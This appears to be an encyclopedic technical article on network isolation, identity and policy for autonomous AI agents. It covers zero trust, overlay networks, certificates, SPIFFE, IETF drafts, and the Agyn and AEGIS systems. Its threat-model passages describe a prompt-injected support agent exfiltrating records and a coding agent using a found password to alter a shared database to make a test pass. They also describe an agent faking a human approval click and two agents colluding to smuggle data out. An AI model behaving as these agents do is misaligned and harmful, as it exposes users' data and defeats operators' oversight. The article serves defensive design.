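# Network isolation for autonomous AI agents: paths that exist only after policy authorises them

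## Background: software agents, network reachability and zero trust

Network isolation for AI agents means limiting which services an agent can exchange data with over a network. An agent here is a program that uses an AI model to choose its own steps and then carries them out, including running code and calling network services. A service is any named resource the agent may need to use over the network, such as a database, a code repository or a model's interface. On most networks, an agent can send data to many services as soon as it starts, and each service has to run its own check on whether to respond.

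Some architectures authorise an agent before it can connect to a service, rather than after. A path, meaning a working route between that one agent and that one service, exists only after a central server has checked the agent's identity and consulted a policy. Engineers call this authorise before connect. It relies on default deny, the rule that nothing may connect unless a policy explicitly allows it. Both ideas are older than AI agents and grew out of attempts to protect company networks from intruders.

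### How an ordinary network delivers traffic

The internet protocol (IP) gives each machine a numerical address and divides data into packets, each carrying the addresses of its sender and destination. A router compares a packet's destination with a table of address prefixes, picks the longest match, and forwards the packet to the neighbouring router listed there. The next router does the same, until the packet arrives. This procedure does not check whether the receiver wants the packet. In *Off by Default!*, Ballani, Chawathe and colleagues (2005) describe the original internet as a design for universal reachability, in which any machine can send any amount of traffic to any other, subject only to congestion control. They also credit this openness with much of the variety of internet applications, because people could introduce new ones without first getting permission.

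A program proves its identity only after it has connected. It opens a connection to a database's address, the database software accepts it, and only then does the database require a password or certificate. By then, the database has already processed data from an unidentified sender. If the code that handles those first bytes has a flaw, an attacker may not need a password. Ballani and colleagues likewise observe that one or a few packets can be enough to take over a machine, so a network defence has to stop them before they arrive.

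Organisations have added several restrictions to this. A firewall is a device or program that drops packets according to rules, usually based on source address, destination address, protocol and port (the number that identifies which program on a machine a packet is for). A subnet is a block of neighbouring addresses. Machines in the same subnet can usually reach each other directly, while traffic between subnets passes through a router, where a firewall can filter it. A virtual private network (VPN) carries a remote machine's traffic through an encrypted tunnel into the organisation's network, so a laptop in a hotel can reach much the same machines as one in the office.

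*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014), an account of how Google rebuilt its corporate network, compares a network protected at its perimeter to a medieval castle with thick walls and one guarded gate, where anyone who gets past the drawbridge has ready access to everything inside. Security engineers use the term lateral movement for an intruder going from the first compromised machine to others on the same network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names unauthorised lateral movement as one of the biggest challenges for federal agencies and adds that perimeter firewalls are less useful against attacks that begin inside the network.

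An AI agent starts inside the organisation's perimeter, because someone there installed it and gave it credentials to do its work. Defences against outsiders therefore do little to contain it, and the most important traffic is often egress, which is traffic leaving the environment where the agent runs.

### What an agent does on a network

*Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes agent systems as designed to perceive their environment, make decisions and take actions towards specific goals without constant human intervention. These systems produce several kinds of network traffic. Unless the model runs on the same machine, the agent must connect to the model's interface to send and receive text at every step. It also runs code, which can open its own connections, as when a package installer downloads a library.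 It uses tools, which are functions its developers provide, often to give it access to a service such as email, search or a ticket system. It may also hand parts of a task to other agents. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), gives deploying code to production as an example of what organisations let agents do with limited human supervision.

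An agent's network destinations are hard to predict because it chooses them as it works. A payroll program contacts the same database and the same bank every month, at addresses a programmer wrote into its configuration, so an administrator can read those addresses and write firewall rules to match. An agent told to find out why last night's sales report is wrong might query a database, read a log server, look up documentation, install a library the documentation mentions, and fetch a sample file from a site it had never contacted before. The same instruction could lead to different destinations a day later, because each step depends on the text the model has read so far. An allowlist, the list of destinations an agent is permitted to contact, may therefore keep the agent from finishing its job if it is short, and may hardly isolate the agent if it is long.

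Agents' short lifetimes add to the difficulty. Griffiths (2026), in *Deep Dive into the Software-Defined Perimeter (SDP) Guide v3*, argues that fixed address ranges and firewall rules are a poor fit for agents that start, run and retire within seconds. Griffiths heads strategic sales at NetFoundry, which sells an alternative, and he offers no measurements, but the mechanism is simple. If an administrator writes a rule for the address of a program that runs for ten seconds, the rule remains after the program ends and applies to whatever software gets that address next.

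### A steered agent and an overreaching agent

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider puts instructions in material that an AI model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. This is the best-known way for an outsider to take control of an agent, but an agent can also do harm with no outsider involved.

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comment on both possibilities in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. Quantum Zeitgeist's news summary, *NIST CAISI Issues Request for Information on Securing AI Agent Systems*, distinguishes between risks from hostile data, including prompt injection, and harmful behaviour that arises without malicious input. It lists misaligned goals and specification gaming as causes of the latter. Specification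 gaming means satisfying the wording of a goal in a way that its author did not intend.

A steered agent is one under an outsider's influence. For example, an agent working through a company's support inbox might read a message containing hidden instructions to collect customer records and post them to a web address. The outsider doesn't need access to the company's network, because the agent already has it, but benefits from the theft only if the records can leave the network. If the agent has no path to the web address, or to any service that would pass the data on, the theft fails even if the model follows the instructions.

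An overreaching agent exceeds its permissions while pursuing its assigned task or a goal of its own. For example, a coding agent that cannot get a test to pass might find a password in a configuration file and use it to alter a shared database. Ensuring that the agent has no network path to that database would help. A block on internet egress would not, because no outsider benefits and no data has to leave the internal network.

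Authentication alone stops neither the steered agent nor the overreaching agent, because both hold genuine credentials and will pass an identity check. Limits on network reach do not depend on judging an agent's intentions correctly, but the agent can still misuse its authorised paths.

Agents also have the vulnerabilities of ordinary software. ANSI mentions exploitable flaws in authentication and memory management, and an attacker who uses one to take over an agent's process is in about the same position as one who succeeds with prompt injection. This overlap may be one reason respondents to NIST's request for information did not call for a wholly new discipline. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report widespread agreement that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant to agents but need adaptation.

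### Zero trust and its components

Most of these architectures draw on a set of principles called zero trust. According to Rose and colleagues, a machine should not be trusted because of its place on the network or because the organisation owns it. An organisation should assume that an attacker is already present, grant access to one resource at a time with the least privilege the task requires, and not treat permission for one resource as permission for another. Their guide uses the word "subject" for whoever asks for access and explicitly includes applications and other non-human entities, so the term covers AI agents.

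Three components do the work:

- The **policy engine** makes the decision to grant, deny or revoke access, using the organisation's policy and whatever it has learned about the subject and its machine.
- The **policy administrator** carries the decision out. It issues any credential that the session needs and orders the communication path to be set up or shut down.
- The **policy enforcement point** sits in the way of the traffic, where it opens, watches and eventually closes the connection.

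Many products merge the policy engine and the policy administrator into a single server, the controller. The enforcement point often comes in two halves, a small connector program on the subject's machine and a gateway in front of the resource. (The guide calls the connector a "device agent", which has nothing to do with AI.)

Rose and colleagues describe an employee's laptop requesting access to a human-resources database. The connector on the laptop forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. If the engine approves, the administrator sends the connector and the database's gateway the details they need to connect, such as an address, a port number and a session key. The two connect and exchange encrypted data only after receiving these details. The administrator can end the connection later, for instance when the session times out or reauthentication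 fails.

The network has a control plane, which decides on connections and configures them, and a separate data plane, which carries the data. The guide requires at least a logical separation between the two and calls for a control plane that ordinary machines cannot reach directly. This is essential for agents, because an agent that could send commands to the policy engine might be able to grant itself any path.

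Every enforcement point has a zone behind it where it cannot control access. Rose and colleagues use the example of an airport, where staff screen each passenger at a checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted equally. Zero trust aims to make this zone as small as possible by moving the enforcement point close to each resource. A zone that contains only a database is about as small as possible, but the gateway in front of it still cannot control connections that the database makes to other systems by a different route.

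Zero trust does not necessarily mean authorise before connect. The guide describes several ways of building it. One, called enhanced identity governance, often gives every machine basic network access and restricts only the resources. The guide acknowledges that a hostile machine can then still scan the network or flood it with traffic. Another approach puts gateways around small groups of resources. A third builds a software network whose controller sets up connections as the policy engine approves them, so the path itself can be withheld until access is authorised. The zero trust label therefore doesn't show whether a product authorises before it connects. NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, part of a later practice guide, describes zero trust as a set of concepts and principles rather than a technical specification that anyone can comply with.

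### Overlay and underlay

A software network of this kind is usually an overlay network, which is built on top of an existing network and has its own addresses or names and its own rules on who may connect. The existing network, called the underlay, carries the overlay's encrypted traffic. A draft specification from the Cloud Security Alliance (2021), an industry association, uses "trusted overlay network" for a design that sets up connections on demand and separates the control and data planes.

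When an agent sends a message across an overlay, software on its machine encrypts the message and wraps it in an ordinary IP packet addressed to another point on the overlay. Routers on the underlay forward the packet like any other but cannot read the message inside. Software at the far end unwraps the message and passes it to the service. The service can have a name on the overlay but no underlay address that the agent can use, so an agent without authorisation has nowhere to send its packets.

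The underlay still works as an ordinary IP network. If the agent's machine can also send plain packets over it, the overlay's rules do not apply to those packets.

### Two ways to write the rule

Suppose the agent that investigates sales reports runs at 10.2.0.15 and needs access to only one database, at 10.3.0.8. An administrator can grant that access in two different ways.

Topology-defined segmentation isolates machines by their place in the network. To give an agent access to one database, the administrator writes a rule that machines in the subnet 10.2.0.0/24 (all addresses that begin with 10.2.0) may open connections to machines in 10.3.0.0/24 on the database port. The rule also lets every other program in the first subnet reach that database, and lets the agent try to connect to every other database in the second. With 20 machines in the first subnet and 12 databases in the second,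 the rule permits 20 × 12 = 240 pairings, although the agent needs only one.

Connection-defined segmentation isolates software by specifying which identities may connect to which services. For example, an administrator writes a rule that the identity "report-agent" may open a connection to the service "sales-db". The rule permits only that pairing, and because it contains no address, it stays correct when the agent or the database moves to another machine.

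Griffiths, who draws this distinction, says that rules about place tend to leave "ambient reachability" inside the zones they approve. That is true of the rule above but somewhat unfair to firewalls in general, since an administrator could have named the two exact addresses and cut the 240 pairings to one. Even then, any other program on the agent's machine would get the same permission, because an address belongs to a machine, and someone would have to rewrite the rule each time the agent moved. Rewriting the rule is a small chore with one agent and one database, but it could become unmanageable with thousands of short-lived agents. Griffiths gives no figures for the labour saved, however, and writes that neither model replaces all others.

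Connection-defined rules depend entirely on the identity, so another program that obtains the credentials of "report-agent" can also reach the database. Neither kind of rule distinguishes a query that deletes a table from one that reads it, because both travel over the same permitted connection.

### How the idea developed

Rose and colleagues trace zero trust to a US defence project called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, a group that publicised the limits of trust based on network location in 2004. They credit John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, with the name.

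The 2005 proposal by Ballani and colleagues worked at a lower level, in the routers. A machine that wanted to receive unsolicited traffic would have to declare this to its nearest router, giving its address, the protocol and port, and optionally a list of permitted senders. Routers would pass these declarations to one another. On receiving a packet, a router would look up the route as usual, then drop the packet if it found no matching declaration. Full lists for every machine would have overwhelmed the routers' memory, so the design compressed them into Bloom filters, data structures that sometimes report a match where there is none but never miss a real one. Some unwanted packets would therefore travel part of the way before a router nearer the destination dropped them. The researchers called their proposal a straw-man design and their simulations an initial sanity check.

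Their scheme would have protected services from unwanted senders, but it would not have confined an agent. Each receiver declares who may send to it, and a machine that only starts connections and waits for replies doesn't need to declare anything. Any public website would declare itself open to everyone, so a steered agent could post stolen data there as easily as it can today. Confining an agent requires something other than the sender or receiver to hold the policy. Ethane, a 2007 design, gave that role to a central controller.

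Google's BeyondCorp, which Ward and Beyer described in 2014, abandoned the privileged internal network. Every request to an internal application goes through an access proxy, which checks the device's certificate and sends the user to a sign-on page if she has not yet signed in. The proxy then tests each request against rules on the user's job group, the state of the device and the level of trust in both. The procedure is the same whether an engineer is in a café or at her desk. However, the proxy faces the internet, and the applications' names are listed in public DNS. Anyone can therefore connect to the proxy, which authorises requests to the applications only after that connection is made.

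Before enforcing default deny during its migration, Google logged which traffic from each device the new rules would have blocked. It turned on blocking for a device once the rules would have allowed more than 99.99 per cent of its traffic over 30 days, and treated another 30 days of successful operation as a strong signal that the device could migrate. Employees have habits, so a month of logs is a fair guide to their next month of traffic, but it is likely to be a poorer guide for an agent whose destinations change with every task.

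In the same year, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its *SDP Specification v1.0* (2014) for a software-defined perimeter (SDP), a design that also hides the service from unauthorised callers. Cloud Security Alliance (2014) announced it along with the result of a public contest, in which attackers around the world sent more than 10 billion packets at a protected server and none got through the first of five layers of controls. This is the sponsor's account of its own test, and it concerns outside attackers, whereas an AI agent arrives with a valid identity and some permissions.

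NIST's 2020 guide gave these ideas a common terminology and listed the software-defined perimeter as one of several ways to build a zero trust architecture. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, then published its *Software-Defined Perimeter (SDP) Specification v2.0* (2022) and, in 2026, a third version of its architecture guide, which according to Griffiths treats AI agents as identities in their own right, alongside human users. NIST turned to agents in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper addresses how to identify agents reliably, which any controller must do before it can grant a path.

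## Identity: how each agent proves who it is

A rule that lets "report-agent" connect to "sales-db" works only if the controller can tell report-agent from every other program on the network. Controllers usually rely on a cryptographic identity, which an agent proves with a private key that it never sends, so no one can copy the key in transit. In the strictest arrangement, each run of an agent gets its own identity, which expires when the run ends.

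### From key pair to certificate

Suppose an analyst asks report-agent why last night's sales figures look wrong, and a platform starts a new copy of the agent to find out. Software on the agent's machine first generates a key pair. The private key stays on the machine and produces digital signatures. The public key can check those signatures but not produce them, so it is safe to share.

Any program can generate a key pair, so having one doesn't prove an agent's identity. The software sends the public key to a certificate authority, a server whose signatures the other machines on the network accept, and signs the request with the private key to prove it holds that key. The authority then checks the run, for instance by confirming with the platform that it started this agent on this machine. If the check succeeds, the authority signs a certificate, a file that contains the agent's name, its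 public key and an expiry time. The usual format is X.509, which websites also use.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing standards could provide such identities for AI agents. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. The draft requires every agent credential to have an expiry time and recommends a short one, with automatic renewal and a fresh check on the agent at each renewal. An organisation can then cut an agent off by refusing to renew its certificate, without telling every service to reject the old one. The agent keeps its access until the current certificate expires, which could take nearly an hour if certificates last one hour.

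### The mutual TLS handshake

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. On an ordinary website only the server proves its identity during the TLS handshake, and the visitor may log in afterwards. In mutual TLS both sides prove their identities. With the current version, TLS 1.3, the handshake goes roughly like this:

1. The two sides exchange random numbers and temporary public keys, from which both calculate the same encryption keys.
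2. The server sends its certificate, along with a signature over the messages so far that it makes with its private key.
3. The agent's software checks that an authority it trusts signed the certificate, that the certificate has the expected name and has not expired, and that the signature matches the public key inside it.
4. The agent's software sends its own certificate and signature, and the server runs the same checks.

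An eavesdropper cannot reuse anything captured from the handshake. The private key never crosses the network, and each signature covers random numbers specific to one handshake, so it is invalid in any other.

In an authorise-before-connect system, the agent's first handshake is with the controller or a gateway, not the database. The controller reads the agent's name from the certificate and looks up what the policy allows. A successful handshake therefore establishes the agent's name but does not give the agent access to anything.

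Kasselman and colleagues describe a practical weakness of mutual TLS. Many networks place a proxy or load balancer in front of a service. This machine often ends the agent's TLS session and opens a new one, so the service sees the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. One remedy is for the agent's software to also sign each request, adding a short token with the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number. The service must check all of these, because otherwise an attacker could capture a signed request and send it again.

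### Addresses, API keys and bearer tokens

An IP address identifies at best a machine, not the program running on it. If an office or data centre sends its traffic through an address translator, an outside service sees one address for all the machines and cannot tell them apart.

An API key is a long random string that a program sends to a service in place of a password. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agents. Such keys usually stay valid for a long time, are hard to replace, and are not tied to a particular program, so if two programs send the same key, the service cannot tell which is the agent.

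A bearer token also works for whoever has it, but it usually expires sooner and may cover only certain services or actions. Kasselman and colleagues describe a hypothetical leak. A service made up of several smaller programs passes an agent's token from one program to the next, and one of them writes it to a log file or crash dump. An attacker finds the token there and sends it back with a new request, perhaps for a larger payment, and the service accepts it. The agent's certificate would have been useless to the attacker without the private key. To reduce the risk, the draft suggests exchanging the incoming token for a transaction token, which is valid only for one transaction with its original details.

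Private keys can also leak if they are stored in ordinary files, because code that the agent runs might be able to read them and send them elsewhere. A security chip can store a key so that software can request signatures but cannot read the key. This prevents copying, but an intruder who controls the agent's process can still request signatures on that machine until the run ends.

Agents have an extra way to leak credentials, because a prompt injection can make a model repeat anything it has read. In a June 2026 review of the draft, Yaron Sheffer asked for an explicit rule that the model must never have access to the agent's credentials, and the July version includes one. In an email quoting Sheffer's review, *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*, Bu (2026) suggests putting all use of credentials behind a separate component that can refuse the model's requests. Some systems go further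 and keep the credentials in a proxy outside the agent's machine.

### SPIFFE names and the IETF draft

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a widely used specification for naming workloads (running programs) and giving them credentials. A SPIFFE name might be `spiffe://example.org/report-agent`. Here, `example.org` is the trust domain, the set of systems that rely on the same authority, and `/report-agent` identifies a workload within it. Like the names in connection-defined rules, the SPIFFE name contains no network address.

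SPIFFE allows three kinds of credential. One is an X.509 certificate, which the agent can use in mutual TLS. Another is a signed token that contains a public key, so the agent can prove it has the matching private key when it makes a request. The third is a short-lived bearer token, which an attacker can copy and use. An organisation can therefore use SPIFFE without its agents proving that they hold a key.

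SPIFFE software can gather evidence about a workload before issuing a credential. When this evidence is signed, engineers call it attestation. It might be a security chip's measurement of the software that started, which can reveal tampering with the operating system, or a record from the platform that launched the container, which is only as reliable as the platform. Even the best evidence describes the software, not the text the agent will later read, and it leaves out the model if, as is common, the model runs on another company's servers.

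The draft by Kasselman and colleagues applies this approach to agents and proposes no new protocols. Each agent gets exactly one identifier in a format from the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), and SPIFFE names qualify. The minutes of a June meeting, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), record Kasselman's argument that AI is software, so existing standards are a starting point, and that identity has to come before authorisation. The six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, several of which sell identity products. By September the working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. It remains a work in progress, and the July text offers design advice rather than test results.

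Sheffer supported the project but thought it suited only some agents. An organisation that builds and runs its own agents can inspect them and issue their credentials, but it may be unable to do either for an agent it rents from another company. He also pointed out that the draft covered issuing and renewing credentials but not removing them. The July version still has no separate removal step. Sheffer wanted retired names to remain on record, since an investigator may need to know months later which agent a log entry refers to.

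### Agyn: a new certificate for every run

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that deletes agent identities. Its agents run on Kubernetes, which starts and stops containers (isolated environments for programs) and groups them into pods. Agyn gives each agent run its own pod and an X.509 certificate for OpenZiti, an open-source overlay network.

A run begins when a user sends a message in a conversation thread. A program called the orchestrator identifies the agent the thread needs, collects that agent's secrets, requests an OpenZiti identity and has Kubernetes create a pod. While active, the agent sends a keep-alive signal every 10 seconds. By default, the orchestrator stops the pod and deletes its network identity after five minutes of inactivity. The agent's files and the thread's history remain, and the next message starts a new pod with the same files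 and a new identity.

Agyn has three identity lifecycles:

- An agent's identity exists from the start of its run until the pod stops.
- Each pod that runs one of the platform's own services enrols itself and holds its identity on a lease. A management program removes identities whose leases have run out.
- Runners (the programs that create agent pods), apps and devices have persistent identities, which they obtain with a service token.

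Only the agents and the platform's services have temporary identities, so the short life of an agent's certificate does not protect the runner that starts it. The agent's own identity may also last longer than its work requires. The agent sends the keep-alive signals, so an attacker who controlled its process could presumably keep sending them. Benkovich and Valkov describe no maximum length for a run and do not give the certificate's lifetime. A hostile instruction in a saved file will also carry over to the next run, even though that run has a clean identity.

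The agent and each MCP server run in separate containers inside the pod. An MCP server offers tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The containers have separate files and processes, and each secret goes only to the container that needs it, usually an MCP server's. A compromised MCP server therefore cannot read the agent's files. However, a proxy inside the pod connects the pod to OpenZiti, and containers in one Kubernetes pod normally share a network address. Unless the proxy distinguishes between the containers, a compromised server could send traffic under the agent's identity.

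Benkovich and Valkov, both affiliated with Agyn's developer, conclude that even a compromised model could not leak credentials or reach unauthorised services, but they report no attack tests. Their evaluation is a table they filled in themselves, comparing five platforms on seven features, and only Agyn gets full marks. The table uses the same symbol for "partial support" and "unknown", so some apparent weaknesses in the other platforms may be gaps in the authors' knowledge. The paper is good evidence that someone can build a system with one certificate per run, but it does not show how well the system withstands an attack.

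### What the certificate identifies

The name "report-agent" could refer to the AI model, the process that calls the model, the container or pod around that process, the task, or the analyst who requested it. These can change separately, so a policy that doesn't distinguish them may grant access to the wrong thing.

An agent's certificate does not identify the model the agent uses. Kasselman and colleagues treat the model as a separate service that the agent has to authenticate to. Thousands of agents may use the same model, and if an agent's owner switches it to a different model, the agent can keep its certificate even though its behaviour may change.

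The certificate also doesn't identify the task. In the draft, an agent receives a "mission", typically in ordinary language, and someone or something has to translate it into a list of services, by a method the draft leaves out of scope. Two copies of report-agent, one correcting a spelling mistake and the other investigating a fraud, could therefore have the same name and permissions. Agyn comes closer because it ties each run to one user and one thread, though a user can make several unrelated requests in a thread.

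The certificate identifies a running instance, which is the process or group of containers that can use a particular private key. The WIMSE group distinguishes an instance from the workload, which is the program in general. Policies normally apply to the workload, because administrators cannot write a rule for every run. But they need to know the instance to shut down one misbehaving copy or find it in a log.

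The group has not fully agreed on these terms. According to the IETF minutes of its July 2026 meeting, one participant opposed the draft for now because it conflated definitions. Another did not believe that all agents are workloads and asked whether an agent with only a client name and a secret would count as one. Such an agent might be a feature inside someone else's software, with no separate process for an authority to inspect.

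### When an agent acts for a person

The analyst's identity matters too, since she may have permission to see sales in only one region. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets her delegate some of her access to the agent without giving it her password. Sharing the password would be a bad solution because the database would then treat everything the agent does as her own work.

The agent sends the analyst to an authorisation server, where she signs in and approves specific access. The server returns a one-time code to the agent. To exchange the code for an access token, the agent must authenticate with its own credential, such as its certificate. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a token with the agent's name in the `client_id` field and the analyst's in the `sub` field. The database must check both, so it can refuse a request if either the agent or the analyst lacks permission. An agent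 working on its own behalf, such as one that runs every night, obtains a token without a user signing in and approving access.

The controller uses the certificate to decide whether the agent gets a path to the database, and the database uses the token to decide what the agent may do there. Sheffer complained that the June draft did not explain when both were necessary. He suggested that a workload identity alone is enough within one organisation if the agent is not acting for anyone else, and that OAuth should be added when there is a delegation to record.

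An agent may also stop mid-task to ask for approval. Kasselman and colleagues do not accept a click in the agent's own window as authorisation. The approval must lead to a grant from the authorisation server, which can send a notification to the user's phone. This matters because, as Sheffer noted, the main threat is the agent exceeding its permissions rather than an outside attacker, and an agent that controls the approval window could report a click that never happened. The notification standard does not fit well with approvals partway through a run, and Kasselman and colleagues say it may need further work.

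### When several programs share an identity

If ten agents each need a different service and each has its own identity, ten permissions are enough. If they share one identity, every agent gets access to all ten services, which makes 100 pairings of agent and service instead of ten. An administrator who revokes the shared identity because one agent has misbehaved also stops the other nine. She may not be able to tell which agent was responsible, because the services' logs show the same name for all of them.

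Carleton (2026) explains in *Workload Authorization Grant* why companies still let agents share identities. Someone who creates an agent for a team's chat channel usually lacks the authority to set up credentials at every outside service the agent will use. In practice, nobody issues separate credentials, so all the agents in an installation use the same one. Carleton works at Anthropic, but the text is an exploratory draft that does not represent the company's position, and most of its sections are placeholders.

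Carleton proposes that an administrator tell each outside service once to trust the platform that hosts the agents. The platform then signs a short statement for each agent, with a permanent name that it never gives to another agent, and the agent exchanges the statement for an access token. To retire an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it. In Carleton's example, a statement lasts five minutes. If the access token lasted ten, a retired agent could keep its access for up to 15 minutes. The statement is itself a bearer credential, so someone who copied it could use it during those five minutes, and Carleton lists proof of possession as unfinished work.

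Agents can also share an identity when one starts another. At the July meeting, Karthik Rampalli described an orchestrating agent whose sub-agents use its credentials, so that every request seems to come from the orchestrator. Another participant asked how the agents could share a credential that requires proof of possession. Such a credential is hard to copy to another machine, but a sub-agent on the same machine may be able to use the orchestrator's key or connection. Giving sub-agents their own identities would require separate keys and some barrier between the processes that hold them.

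### A valid identity in a hijacked agent

A steered or overreaching agent still has a valid certificate, so its handshakes succeed as usual.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, study this problem in high-performance computing, where many researchers share a cluster of powerful machines. An agent there inherits the credentials of the user who starts it. If a user has access to projects A, B and C, an agent she starts for project A can read all three. The cluster permits the agent's encrypted messages to the model's interface, so an attacker could hide instructions in a shared data file and have the agent send out confidential data inside those messages.

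The AEGIS system attests to an agent's behaviour rather than to its software. Each agent has a profile that specifies which files, network destinations and tools it may use, how much data it may send, and whether it may share data with other agents. A user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, the program that schedules work on the cluster, so that an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one.

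A monitoring program on each machine then watches six kinds of request to the operating system's kernel, including requests to open a file, connect to an address and start a program. Every second it signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also compares agents with one another and raises an alert if one agent writes to a file that another reads shortly afterwards. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its access to shared files, or suspend or end its job.

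Li and colleagues tested this on one machine with four attacks: instructions in a shared file, instructions in a temporary folder on a shared machine, a compromised tool, and two agents cooperating to smuggle data out. They ran each attack three times, and AEGIS detected all 12 attempts, with a median delay of about half a second. The delay mostly reflects the one-second reporting interval, because the researchers launched the attacks midway through it. Before detection, the agents sent a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. That is very little scientific data, but enough to contain a common type of private key, which is 32 bytes long.

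The verifier used about 0.04 per cent of the processor's time. The monitoring added more overhead. In tests that only repeated one kind of request, opening files took 24 per cent longer and reading them 28 per cent longer. The authors regard these as upper bounds. In a separate simulation with 500 agents, the overhead was about 4 per cent.

Li and colleagues also replayed the four attacks in a controlled test program, where three simpler defences each detected two of them and a fourth detected none. AEGIS again detected all four, but removing any one of its specialised checks let one attack through, and a profile based only on file paths detected none. Detecting the compromised tool in this test required an optional list of known injection patterns, which an attacker could try to evade by rewording the instructions. The researchers devised both the attacks and the defence, so detecting all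 four does not show how well AEGIS would do against someone trying to avoid it. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions, but with so few actions the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7 per cent.

Network isolation would have helped with at least one of the attacks. AEGIS's network rules caught the instructions in the temporary folder when the agent tried to contact a destination outside its profile. AEGIS reported the connection half a second later, whereas a default-deny network with the same list of destinations would have blocked it. Behavioural attestation adds more when the agent misuses a path it is allowed to use, for example by reading a forbidden file and sending its contents to the model's interface.

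A signed summary from AEGIS is evidence that the kernel recorded certain file accesses, connections and programs during a particular second. It doesn't include the agent's reasons or the contents of encrypted messages. A hijacked agent could stay within its profile by reading only permitted files and sending small amounts of data to the model's interface. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile, and recommend human review where security matters most. They also assume that the kernel, the monitoring program and the scheduler are trustworthy, so an attacker who gained full control of the machine could falsify the evidence.

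## Policy: deciding which agent may reach which service

When report-agent requests a path to sales-db, the controller identifies the agent by its certificate and uses a policy to decide whether to grant the path. The policy must allow enough access for the agent to do its job, but not so much that the agent is nearly as free as it would be on an ordinary network.

### A policy as a set of pairs

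A policy is a set P of pairs (a, s), where a is an agent and s is a service. Under default deny, the controller lets agent a connect to service s only if (a, s) is in P, so an empty policy blocks every connection.

In this simple form, P has only permissions. A new rule can add pairs but never remove them, so an administrator who has allowed too much cannot fix this by adding a stricter rule. She has to find the rule that is too broad and narrow or delete it.

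An administrator can also attach a condition c to a pair, which the controller tests when the agent asks to connect. There are four common kinds:

- Time: report-agent may reach sales-db only between 2 and 4 a.m.
- State of the machine or workload: the agent may connect only if attestation shows that it is running approved software.
- Task: a support agent may reach the billing system only while it is handling a refund.
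- Human approval: a deployment agent may reach the production server only after an engineer agrees.

An agent's task is the hardest policy condition to check. A clock gives the time, and a security chip can provide evidence about the software, but often only the agent can report what it is working on. A hijacked agent could gain access to a service by naming a task that permits it. It is safer to get the task from the platform that started the run, although the platform may have only the user's original request.

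### Roles, dialling and binding in OpenZiti

NetFoundry's *Policies* describes three kinds of policy in OpenZiti, the overlay network that Agyn uses. The most important, the service policy, links identities to services. To avoid listing every pair, an administrator puts tags called role attributes on identities and services, and writes rules about the tags. A rule might let every identity tagged `#coding` use every service tagged `#build`. A rule can also name a single identity or service with an @ sign.

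If a rule lists several tags, a setting determines whether an identity needs all of them ("allOf") or at least one ("anyOf"). Suppose an administrator wants a rule to cover finance agents in Europe, and the network has three finance agents and eight European agents, with one agent in both groups. The rule covers only that agent under "allOf", but 3 + 8 − 1 = 10 agents under "anyOf".

Tags save work because a new coding agent needs only the right tag to get its access. But anyone who can edit tags can also open paths without changing a policy.

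In OpenZiti, an identity needs dial permission to connect to a service, and bind permission to host it and receive other identities' connections. Each service policy grants only one of these permissions, according to NetFoundry's *Components*. Few agents need to bind anything. If report-agent could bind sales-db, it might be able to pose as the database, collect other agents' queries and send back false answers.

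The other two kinds of policy concern edge routers, the machines through which traffic enters and leaves the overlay. An edge router policy sets which identities may use which routers, and a service edge router policy does the same for services. NetFoundry suggests using them to reserve capacity or to comply with laws on where people may access a service. Agent a can connect to service s only if all of these hold:

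- A service policy lets a dial s, and a passes any checks attached to that policy.
- A host h has permission to bind s and is ready to accept connections.
- At least one router that is online is open to both a and s.
- At least one router that is online is open to both h and s.

Different routers can meet the last two conditions, because other routers can carry the traffic between them. NetFoundry's *Service router policies* explains that if the agent's side has no suitable router, the logs typically show a "no routers online" error, and if the host's side has none, the error is "no terminators". Router policies can therefore block a connection that a service policy allows, but they cannot allow one that it doesn't. In practice they may block little, because the system in NetFoundry's set-up guide *Service Topologies* has a default rule that lets every identity use any router tagged `#public`.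 If the services share those routers, nearly all the separation between agents comes from the service policies.

### Twenty agents and twelve services

For example, a company with 20 agents and 12 services has 240 possible agent-service pairs. An administrator can tag the agents by job and write one dial policy for each group.

| Agents | Number | Services each agent may dial | Allowed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
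| Coding | 12 | Code repository, package mirror, test database, model interface | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| Support | 5 | Ticket system, customer database, model interface | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Finance | 3 | Ledger, model interface | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Total | 20 | | 69 |

The policy allows 69 of the 240 pairs, or about 29 per cent. No agent has a path to payroll, personnel records, backups, the deployment server or the payment system. An attacker who takes over a finance agent can connect directly to two services instead of 12. The count gives every pair equal weight, but some are more dangerous than others, and three paths to the ledger could matter more than 12 paths to a package mirror.

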